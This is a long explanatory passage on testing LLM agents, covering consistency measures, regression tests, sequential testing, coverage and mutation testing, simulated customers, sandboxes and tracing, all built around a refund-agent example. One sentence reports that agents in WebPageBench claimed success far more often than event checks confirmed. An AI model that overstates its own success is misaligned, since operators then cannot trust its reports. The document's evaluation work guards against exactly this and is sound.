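Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages do not show how often a model fails at everyday questions. They also do not measure agents, which take many more steps and so have more chances to make a mistake. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, but each tried a question only once, so their consistency is unknown.

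### Whether consistency needs its own measure

Rabanser and colleagues argue in their appendix that high accuracy ensures consistency only when it is near perfect. They are answering the objection that agents will become consistent anyway as models improve, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Until accuracy is near perfect, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways. One might fail on a fixed set of tasks, which lets engineers find and fix the problems, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

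An agent with an average accuracy of a must have an outcome consistency score of at least (2a − 1)². The most accurate agent in the study averaged 80%, at which consistency could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to it. At 99% accuracy, consistency must be at least 0.96. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on easy questions suggest that the strongest models are already close to that level on simple tasks. On long tasks with tools, models released up to May 2026 were still far from it in the study.

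The other objection is that variety can be useful. Someone who asks for ideas wants different ones each time, and an agent that can do a task in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. A model also needs to try different methods during training to find better ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise developers to leave out, or give less weight to, any measure that conflicts with the agent's purpose. The refund shop might ignore the order in which its agent looks things up, welcome some variety in the wording of replies, and still require the same decision for every customer with the same claim.

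## Deciding whether an agent has become worse

Because an agent's results vary between runs, its success rate will usually differ from one test to the next even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the shop edits its refund agent's prompt and repeats its test of 200 requests. The old version handled 188 correctly (94%) and the new one handles 180 (90%). If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time.

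### Three verdicts

Engineers usually allow a tolerance, which is the largest fall in the success rate that they will accept. The agent has regressed if:

new success rate < old success rate − tolerance

A test gives only estimates of the two rates, so Bhardwaj allows three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fail | Chance would produce so large a fall less than 5% of the time, and the observed fall is at least as large as the tolerance |
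| Pass | The fall is not significant at 5%, and the test had enough runs to detect a fall as large as the tolerance 90% of the time |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

With a tolerance of three points, the shop's result is inconclusive. The 7% is above the 5% limit, and the shop would need about 1,300 runs of each version to detect a three-point fall reliably.

If the true fall is exactly equal to the three-point tolerance, the observed fall will be smaller than the tolerance about half the time, so the agent will fail the test only about half the time, however many runs the shop does. Bhardwaj's proof that the test has 90% power does not account for this. The shop can avoid the problem by setting the tolerance well below the fall it most wants to catch.

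With a large enough test, a real fall of one point becomes statistically significant even though it is below the tolerance, and the result counts as neither a pass nor a fail. An equivalence test handles this case better because it calculates a range of plausible values for the fall and passes the agent if the whole range is below the tolerance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests to look for changes in models' behaviour.

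### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 90% power. If it has to estimate both success rates, the number of runs it needs for each version is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 1.282 from the 90% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215.

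| Fall in success rate | Runs of the new version if the old rate is known | Runs of each version if both rates are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 100 | about 215 |
| 80% to 77% | about 1,600 | about 3,200 |

The middle column applies if the shop has so many old runs that it can treat the old rate as exact, or if it is testing against a fixed requirement such as 90%. Reusing stored runs of the old version also saves money, but the provider may have changed its servers since those runs were made. Running both versions in the same week keeps the shop from mistaking the provider's changes for the effect of its own edit.

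These numbers make testing expensive. Bhardwaj puts the cost of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At that price, 50 test scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Showing that a failure is rare takes far more runs. By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. This is because an agent that failed at a rate of 3/n would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of completing n runs without a failure. To show that its agent pays the wrong person less than once in 100,000 runs, the shop would need 300,000 runs without a wrong payment. Even at 15 cents each, the price in one of Bhardwaj's customer-support examples, those runs would cost $45,000.

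### Running the same tasks on both versions

The shop gave both versions the same 200 requests, so it can also compare them request by request. Suppose the new version failed 11 requests that the old one had handled, and handled 3 that the old one had failed. The two versions had the same result on the other 186.

McNemar's test uses only the 14 requests whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and the chance of 11 or more changing for the worse would be 2.9%. The totals are the same as before, but the fall is now significant as well as larger than the three-point tolerance, so the new version fails.

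For a paired test, the part of the formula in square brackets becomes b + f − (b − f)², where b is the share of tasks that broke and f the share that the new version fixed. If a fall from 80% to 77% comes from 10% of tasks breaking and 7% being fixed, the shop needs about 1,600 tasks instead of 3,200. If 5% broke and 2% were fixed, it needs about 660.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Pairing the two models' results on each question reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to have 80% power to detect a gap of the size observed.

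Pairing removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others, but each version's results still vary randomly between runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) recommends reducing this randomness by averaging several runs of each task. As an example, Wang uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, to compare two models during training. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging each task's results over five successive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

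Similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the shop writes ten versions of one refund request, the agent may fail all ten for the same reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore treats a question and its paraphrases as a single unit. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. On another benchmark, Kotawala compared each of the top ten models with the next one down. Four of the nine comparisons had too few questions, rising to six when the calculation allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

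### Stopping a test early

An engineer could save runs by checking the results as they come in. But stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate well above 5%, because every check is another chance to be misled by bad luck. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a check after every run without this problem.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. After each run, it updates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at 80% than at 90%. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. The test stops when the ratio reaches one of two bounds:

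fail: (1 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 18

pass: 0.10 / (1 − 0.05) = 0.105

The 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm and the 0.10 is the chance of missing a real fall. One test might go like this:

| Runs so far | Successes | Failures | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | Continue |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.56 | Continue |
| 15 | 11 | 4 | 4.38 | Continue |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 12.3 | Continue |
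| 21 | 14 | 7 | 24.6 | Fail |

An agent that never failed would pass after 20 runs. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed test needs. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for an agent that has fallen to 80%, but the formula in the same paper gives about 54.) If the true rate is about 85%, the average is about 80 runs, and a single test can take more than 100. A team that caps the number of runs will therefore get some inconclusive results.

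The order of the tasks also matters when an evaluation can stop early, because an agent that gets the easy requests first can pass before it reaches the hard ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes a Bayesian method for stopping evaluations early, therefore requires a random order. It also warns that the decision to stop may be invalid if the model changes during the test.

### Behavioural fingerprints

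A pass or fail verdict discards most of the information in a run. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay software also turns each trace into a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which describe such things as the mix of tool calls, the number of steps, the length of the reply, errors and cost. It then uses a statistical test called Hotelling's T² to compare the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. If a fingerprint had only one number, the formula would be:

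T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (difference between the means)² / variance

Suppose the refund agent makes 5.0 tool calls on average in 20 old runs and 4.6 in 20 new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets. T² is then 10 × 0.16 / 0.25 = 6.4, which is above the 5% threshold of about 4.1. When the test compares several measurements at once, a covariance matrix replaces the variance. The matrix accounts for measurements that usually rise and fall together, such as steps and cost, so the test does not count the same change twice.

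This test could catch an agent that has stopped checking customers' identity but still makes the right payment. But it would also raise an alarm if the agent stopped looking up each order twice, which would be an improvement. T² measures how much behaviour has changed, so an engineer still has to find out whether the agent got worse.

### AgentAssay's results

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). The 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. Most were short. In the first 5,250, the average length ranged from 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model. The comparison of testing methods used four of the models:

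| Method | Average runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 94% |

The fingerprint test found a difference of some kind 86% of the time. The pass/fail tests' 0% was correct, because the agents' success rate stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj planted no regressions, so comparing the two figures does not show that fingerprints are better at finding them. Bhardwaj also describes no deliberate change to the agents that would explain the differences. If the agents were unchanged, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate.

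A null test, which compares two samples from the same model, would show how often the method raises a false alarm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test. Bhardwaj says experiments with planted regressions are in preparation.

The 78% saving from sequential testing also depends on the agents having passed every run. The test always stopped after 22 runs, as it would for an agent that never fails. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Wald's formulas suggest a saving closer to 50%.

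The number of independent checks is also unclear. The fixed method alone had 250 checks of 100 runs each. That would be 25,000 runs, more than three times the total for the whole study, so the checks must have shared runs. Parts of the paper's text also give detection rates of 79% and 98%, while its table gives 86% and 94%.

The full system's 100% saving applies only to checks on existing recordings, such as comparing stored traces with a contract or calculating AgentAssay's coverage measures. Those traces come from the old configuration, so they can't show what a new prompt or model will do. Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires running the new version.

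### When the average hides a regression

Suppose the shop tests another new version, which handles 188 of the 200 requests, the same number as the original. Twenty of the requests concern gifts. The original handled 18 of these and the new version handles 12, but it handles six more of the other 180. Overall success is still 94%, while success on gifts has fallen from 90% to 60%.

A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied these flips in five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. They used four different prompts to ask each model to label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible update.

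Accuracy fell in 58.8% of prompt and update combinations. Across all updates, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised accuracy, it broke at least one correct answer 87.9% of the time. For example, one update raised a prompt's accuracy by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

Some flips happen by chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on a task under both versions, it will pass under the old version and fail under the new one 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. But Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of the flips occurred on inputs for which the model gave the same answer in 20 repeated runs, so randomness probably does not explain most of them.

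One paper concludes that testing every answer separately would cause too many alarms, while a single overall score would hide too much. It proposes testing slices, which are groups of related cases, and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. In the set of GitHub discussions used in the study, 90% of the negative flips (answers that changed from right to wrong) were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. The models only labelled text, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

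Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, applied the idea to a coding agent. They compared its results on SWE-bench Verified before and after four changes:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
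| Tool calls instead of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The third change did little more than rename the command for submitting work and clarify when to use it, yet the agent's solve rate fell by 5.8 points. Anthropic made a similarly small edit when it limited the length of Claude Code's replies, which lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%.

CASPER forms its slices automatically from the old version's traces. It measures ten features of each run, such as the share of steps spent on testing, and searches for groups of tasks on which the agent behaved alike and mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, it runs one to four tasks from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely the agent is to have got worse on them, so engineers can examine the most suspicious ones first. CASPER scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the affected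 slices appeared in the ranking.

The counts of worse slices are probably too high. Muse and colleagues counted any rise in failures as a regression, and the slices averaged only eight to ten tasks. They also grouped tasks partly by whether the old version had solved them. A slice in which every task succeeded cannot improve, and some of the successes may have been lucky. If each of ten such tasks had a 97% chance of succeeding again, the slice would look worse 26% of the time even if the agent had not changed. Running the old version twice would show how many slices look worse by chance.

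### False alarms across many tests

Testing slices separately produces more false alarms, just as hourly monitoring does. If the shop runs 50 independent tests at the 5% level on an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%, so a rule that blocks a release when any test fails would block almost every release.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 must reach 0.1%. The Holm correction, which AgentAssay uses, keeps the same overall limit on false alarms but misses fewer real changes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a less strict threshold than the one before, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. With four tests, it might go like this:

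| p-value | Holm threshold | Regression? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.0250 | No |
| 0.200 | Not needed | No |

Bonferroni would have used 0.0125 for all four and found only one regression.

Stricter thresholds require more runs. At the 0.1% level, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% power takes about 480 runs of each version instead of 215. For 50 scenarios, that is about 48,000 runs in total.

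The shop can miss fewer regressions by retesting any slice that looks worse in the first test. Suppose gift requests are one of ten slices, and six gift requests broke while none improved. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, the chance of all six being for the worse would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.5%. The shop can then run both versions several more times on gift requests alone. Because it is now testing only one slice, it can use the ordinary 5% threshold, as long as it leaves out the runs from the first test.

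## Which actions, conditions and environments the tests reach

A test result covers only the situations the tests create. If none of the shop's 200 requests leads the refund agent to ask staff for approval, repeating them a hundred times will not show what the agent does when staff refuse.

Programmers usually measure the reach of their tests with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Branch coverage is stricter because it counts both outcomes of every decision in the code. Coverage is a poor measure of an agent's behaviour because the model, not the code, makes the important decisions. The refund agent's control loop sends the conversation to the model, runs the tool the model picks and returns the result. An ordinary refund executes nearly every line of that loop, and a run in which the agent pays a stranger executes the same lines.

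Code coverage is more useful for checking the rest of the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten popular open-source agents. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines in the code that handles the model's output, for example by reading a tool call and running the right tool. Of 700 sampled decisions in this code, only 26% had every outcome tested, and 50% were never reached. The tests fully covered 38% of the decisions about tool calls, but only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's steps. Tool calls have a fixed format that is easy to imitate in a test, while error recovery often depends on what happened earlier in the run.

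The projects ranged from 5% of these lines in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable helpers that produce realistic fake model replies and tool results, so new tests took less work to set up.

### Five measures of coverage

Bhardwaj proposes five measures for agents, all calculated from traces. Suppose the refund agent has five tools, called `verify_customer`, `look_up_order`, `read_policy`, `ask_staff` and `pay_refund`. Its scores might be:

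| Measure | Calculation | Refund agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools called / tools available | 5 / 5 | 1.00 |
| Decision paths | Different paths seen / estimated total | 30 / 42 | 0.71 |
| States | 1 − e^(−states seen / states expected) | 1 − e^(−40/40) | 0.63 |
| Boundaries | Tool parameters tried near their extremes / all such parameters | 3 / 6 | 0.50 |
| Models | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |

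A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a run. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

estimated total = paths seen + (paths seen once)² / (2 × paths seen twice)

If the tests produced 30 paths, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice, the estimated total is 30 + 144/12 = 42 paths, and coverage is 30/42, or 0.71. The estimate is higher when many paths appeared only once, because this suggests that there are more to find. Coverage can therefore fall when the tests improve. If one more run produces a new path, the estimate rises to about 45 and coverage drops to 0.69.

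A state combines the agent's position in its control flow, its stored variables and the recent conversation, simplified so that similar states count as one. The number of states has no natural maximum, so the formula gives each new state less credit than the last. Reaching exactly the expected number of states gives a score of 0.63.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, here 0.65. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a team can't make up for ignoring one completely.

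Boundary coverage measures whether tests try the smallest and largest values that a tool accepts, such as a refund of one cent. It can miss the limits in the shop's policy, $200 and 30 days, because they lie well inside the ranges the tool accepts. Tests could score 1.00 for boundaries without trying a refund of $201.

### Safe tools in a dangerous order

Two tests are enough to call all five tools:

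```text
Test 1:   verify_customer > look_up_order > read_policy > pay_refund > reply
Test 2:   verify_customer > look_up_order > read_policy > ask_staff > pay_refund > reply
Untested: verify_customer > look_up_order > read_policy > pay_refund > pay_refund > reply
```

The untested sequence could happen if the payment tool sends the money but times out before confirming it. The agent assumes the payment failed and pays again, so the customer gets $160 for an $80 pair of headphones. Tool coverage is already 100% after the first two tests.

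The shop cannot test every sequence of calls, since five tools allow 19,530 sequences of up to six calls. Path coverage doesn't solve this, because it estimates unseen paths from the tests' own runs. If the payment tool never times out in those runs, they provide no evidence about double payments. A path also leaves out the arguments of each call, so an agent that verifies one customer and refunds another customer's order follows the same path as Test 1.

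Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked for risky combinations of this kind in 157 open-source agents. In 149 agents, they found a route by which a stored password or key could enter a tool call and then end up in a log or an outside service. Each step, such as reading a setting or calling a tool, is ordinary on its own. The researchers describe these routes as situations to review and did not confirm that any was a vulnerability.

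The shop can find its own dangerous sequences by starting from the actions it cannot undo. For `pay_refund`, it might list a second payment after a timeout, a payment before staff have replied and a payment on an order that belongs to someone else. It can then write a test that creates the conditions for each one.

### Damaging the agent on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect faults by deliberately damaging a program and running its tests on the damaged copy, or mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. When Xiong and colleagues did this to the code that handles model output, the ten projects' tests killed only 34% of the mutants on average. The tests never ran the damaged code for about 38% of mutants, and ran it without failing for about 26%, a weakness that measuring coverage alone would have missed.

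Bhardwaj extends the method to the parts of an agent that are not code:

| Part | Kinds of damage | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder instructions, add irrelevant text, delete an instruction | Delete the instruction to confirm the customer's identity |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, add misleading information to a description | Remove `ask_staff` |
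| Model | Switch to a similar model or a weaker one | Use a smaller model from the same provider |
| Context | Cut it short, add irrelevant passages, reorder passages | Cut off the second half of the refund policy |

An agent's results vary even without damage, so one different answer does not count as a kill. Bhardwaj requires a change in the statistical verdict, a significant and large enough change in the success rate, or a significant change in the pattern of behaviour, such as which tools the agent calls. The mutation score is:

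mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it. If the shop makes ten mutants, finds that one is equivalent, and its tests kill six, its score is 6/9, or 67%.

Suppose the shop deletes the instruction to check identity and the agent stops checking. The success rate stays the same because every request in the shop's tests comes from the real customer. A test that compares tool calls would kill this mutant, but one that checks only payments would not. If the mutant survived, the shop would know to add a test in which the request comes from a stranger who knows an order number.

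A mutant can also survive because the agent is robust. Replacing "summarise" with "condense" should make no difference to a good agent. Nobody can prove in general that two agents are equivalent, so Bhardwaj presumes they are if many runs show no significant difference. Those runs need to include situations from outside the test suite. Otherwise the shop would classify every mutant its tests missed as equivalent, and its mutation score would always be 100%.

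The main obstacle to checking the tests themselves is the number of runs required. Running each of 12 mutants 30 times on each of 50 scenarios would take 18,000 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that using only the most informative 30% of the kinds of damage, and stopping each comparison early, would cut this by 85%, which still leaves 2,700 runs.

### Changing the wording, the tools and the data format

Mutation testing damages the agent to assess the tests. Perturbation testing leaves the agent alone and changes its conditions to assess the agent. Rabanser and colleagues used three kinds of change in their study of 15 models:

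- **Wording:** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions.
- **Faults:** tools returned errors, such as timeouts and failed logins, with a probability of 20%.
- **Format:** the researchers changed such things as the names of fields and the layout of dates and tool responses.

They score each kind with the same ratio:

robustness = the smaller of 1 and (accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy)

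If the refund agent succeeds on 94% of requests normally and 80% of reworded ones, its robustness to wording is 80/94, or 0.85. The ratio separates robustness from ability, so an agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks under both conditions scores 1. An agent also scores 1 if rewording breaks 20 requests and fixes 20 others, because the ratio only reflects the net change. Scores are capped at 1, which biases them slightly downward, because luck under the changed conditions can lower a score but can't raise it above 1.

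Most models scored close to 1 for faults and format. Their scores varied much more for wording, where the newest models were only modestly better than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since the models coped with real technical failures but not with rephrased requests. A shop can't choose how its customers phrase their requests, so sensitivity to wording is the more worrying weakness for the refund agent.

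Rabanser and colleagues note that they tried only a subset of the changes agents meet, so the near-perfect scores for faults and format do not show that agents can handle whatever goes wrong in use. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, an agent that simply tries up to three times will succeed 99.2% of the time. But retrying is the wrong response when a payment has gone through without confirmation, and it doesn't help if the order-lookup tool returns a wrong delivery date without an error message or if a supplier permanently changes how a tool works.

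Other experiments found more harm from faults. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added network failures, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to three established tests of agents that use websites, and success rates fell significantly on all three. Its agents were older and had to read web pages designed for people, whereas those in the Princeton study could often call a tool directly, so the two results don't contradict each other.

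Websites also change their design. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested agents on six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each modelled on a different era of web design. The 231 goals and the underlying data stayed the same, so any difference in success came from the design. Agents that worked from screenshots were more vulnerable to the changes than those that read the page as text. Text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version. The study tested only open-source agents, including small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it does not show how much a redesign would affect the strongest commercial models.

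*WebPageBench* (2026) makes smaller changes, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. Its mock websites record every action as an event, and a program uses these events to check whether the agent succeeded. Agents claimed success far more often than this check confirmed it, and the size of the gap depended on the harness.

### Simulated customers

A test of a customer-service agent also needs a customer, and most teams use a language model to play one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the easiest ones.

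The simulated customers were easier to help than people. They gave their name, email address and order number at once, while people tended to reveal details gradually. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. People also complained more when the agent made mistakes. Lyft's team had noticed the same pattern with its riders.

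The human participants were paid to play a role, so real customers may differ from them too. The success rates also come from τ-bench's automatic check, which has known errors. Participants rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful. But the tasks, agent and check were the same for people and simulators, so the difference between their success rates is more trustworthy than either rate.

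*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators can also make an agent look worse. The researchers chose 18 τ-bench retail tasks, spread evenly from those the agent never solved with a simulated customer to those it always solved. Its average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45% with people in the United States. The gaps were larger within some groups of tasks, and they went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and with 39% on those it had solved 60% of the time. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent that was unlucky in all five runs of a task would tend to do better on it next time.

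The agent also succeeded with 51% of speakers of Standard American English but 39% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results matched real results less closely for the second group. A shop that tests only with simulated customers could miss this difference.

A change in the simulator can look like a change in the agent during regression testing. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76%. The shop should therefore record the simulator's model and prompt in its manifest and keep both fixed when comparing the old and new versions of the agent.

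Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, but it made the simulator less like people overall, even though some of its habits became more human. They recommend running most tests with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Copies of websites and live websites

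A sandbox is a private copy of an environment, where an agent can do no real harm. The shop's sandbox might contain invented orders and a payment system in test mode. Engineers can reset a sandbox after every run, which keeps repeated tests comparable, but it lacks many of the difficulties of real use.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) compares agents' results on copied websites and on real ones:

| Model | Success on copied websites | Success on real websites |
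|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models did about a third worse on real websites, though the three models ranked in the same order. The tasks differed between the two settings, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

Tests on live websites risk placing real orders and making real bookings. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this when it tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying something or applying for a job, across 144 websites. For each task, a person completed the steps and identified the final request that would submit the order or form. When an agent later sent that request, a browser extension recorded its contents and blocked it. The extension blocked the right request in every human trial run.

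Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Newer models may do much better. Websites often blocked the agent as a suspected robot, so some of the failures were not its mistakes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a failure on a live site can reflect the site's restrictions as well as the agent's limits. If a website strengthens its defences between two tests, an unchanged agent will seem to have regressed.

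Blocking the last request also prevents such a test from showing how the agent handles a declined card or a missing confirmation. For example, the test could not reveal whether the refund agent would pay twice after a timeout.

Even a sandbox can change if its data depend on the calendar. Suppose a test order has a delivery date of 10 November. The agent should pay on 5 December, when the order is 25 days old, but refuse on 11 December, when it is 31 days old. A test that still expects a payment on 11 December will report a regression even though the agent is following the policy. Engineers can prevent this by setting delivery dates relative to the day of the test or by giving the sandbox a fixed clock.

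### What developers test

Dai and colleagues counted the kinds of tests in their 157 projects, all of which had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub:

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 49.7% |
| Tests with malicious instructions or similar attacks | 5.1% |

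The study found that tests of behaviour over several tool calls were much less systematic than conventional tests. The table shows only whether a project had at least one test of each kind, not whether the tests worked. Companies may also keep their evaluations private even when they publish the agent's code, so actual practice could be better than the table shows.

Huo and colleagues cite another study of open-source agents in which only 7% to 8% of tests concerned qualities such as security, speed and recovery from failure, and most of those were about security. They also note that there is no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, so each team relies on its own judgement.

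Many of the conventional tests don't run a model. All ten projects that Xiong and colleagues studied made extensive use of mocks, which are fake components that replace the model and other outside services and return prepared replies. These tests use few resources, give the same result every time, and can reveal faults in the harness. But if the shop replaced its model with one that ignored the refund policy, every test with a fake model would still pass.

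Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for the harness code that handles model output. It found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents it tested. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. In a separate trial on 250 past faults, its tests missed 83% but detected 43, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose tool.

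### Turning live failures into tests

Live use exposes situations that nobody thought to test. Huo and colleagues advise companies to give users a way to report problems, match each report to its trace, and deal first with the failures that are most frequent or costly. Suppose the shop discovers that its agent paid a customer twice. It could turn the incident into a test as follows:

1. Find the trace and remove the customer's personal details.
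2. Recreate the order, the policy text and the tool results in the sandbox, including the timeout after the payment.
3. Write a check that the payment system contains exactly one refund.
4. Run the old version several times to confirm that the test can fail.
5. Fix the agent, run the new version and keep the test for future changes.

Recreating the timeout saves many runs. If payments time out in one of every 20 runs on average, the shop would need about 59 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one timeout. Recreating the timeout in every run means that every run tests the agent's response to it.

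Users don't report every error. A customer will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but may not if it pays them $160 instead of $80. The shop therefore also needs to check a random sample of traces and compare its payment records with its orders.

A test set made from past failures is good for catching them if they return, but its pass rate does not estimate how often the agent succeeds with customers. The set contains too many unusual cases, and the shop has already changed the agent to pass them. For that estimate, the shop can keep a separate random sample of recent requests and replace it regularly. It should not use the sample to improve the prompt, because the agent's score on it would then become too high as well.

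## Recording runs and replaying them

The shop can turn a live failure into a test only if it recorded the failure in enough detail. Recording also lets it replay a run, which means rerunning some or all of the agent's code with stored responses in place of the model and the tools.

### One refund as a trace

Each span gives a step's start, its end and the larger step it belongs to. For the broken headphones, the trace might contain ten spans (times in seconds):

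```text
invoke_agent refund-agent            0.0 – 9.1
    chat                             0.0 – 1.4
    execute_tool verify_customer     1.4 – 1.7
    chat                             1.7 – 2.9
    execute_tool look_up_order       2.9 – 3.1
    chat                             3.1 – 4.3
    execute_tool read_policy         4.3 – 4.4
    chat                             4.4 – 6.2
    execute_tool pay_refund          6.2 – 7.5
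    chat                             7.5 – 9.1
```

Each "chat" is a call to the model, which picks the next tool or writes the reply. Spans also have fields. Three of the ten might look like this:

```yaml
- span: invoke_agent refund-agent
  span_id: a1
  gen_ai.agent.version: 8c21e07
  gen_ai.conversation.id: conv_5512

- span: chat                               # the fourth model call
  span_id: a8
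  parent_id: a1
  gen_ai.request.model: example-model-2026-09-15
  gen_ai.response.model: example-model-2026-09-15
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens: 3900
  gen_ai.usage.output_tokens: 62

- span: execute_tool pay_refund
  span_id: a9
  parent_id: a1
  gen_ai.tool.name: pay_refund
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments: {order: 1041, amount: 80}   # off by default
  gen_ai.tool.call.result: {status: paid}                 # off by default
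```

The parent IDs let software rebuild the tree even if the spans arrive out of order. The conversation ID connects this run to the customer's other messages. The last two fields matter most to the shop, but standard recording software leaves them out unless someone turns them on. Without them, the trace shows that the agent issued a refund but not the amount or the order, so paying $800 instead of $80 would leave almost the same trace.

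### OpenTelemetry's shared field names

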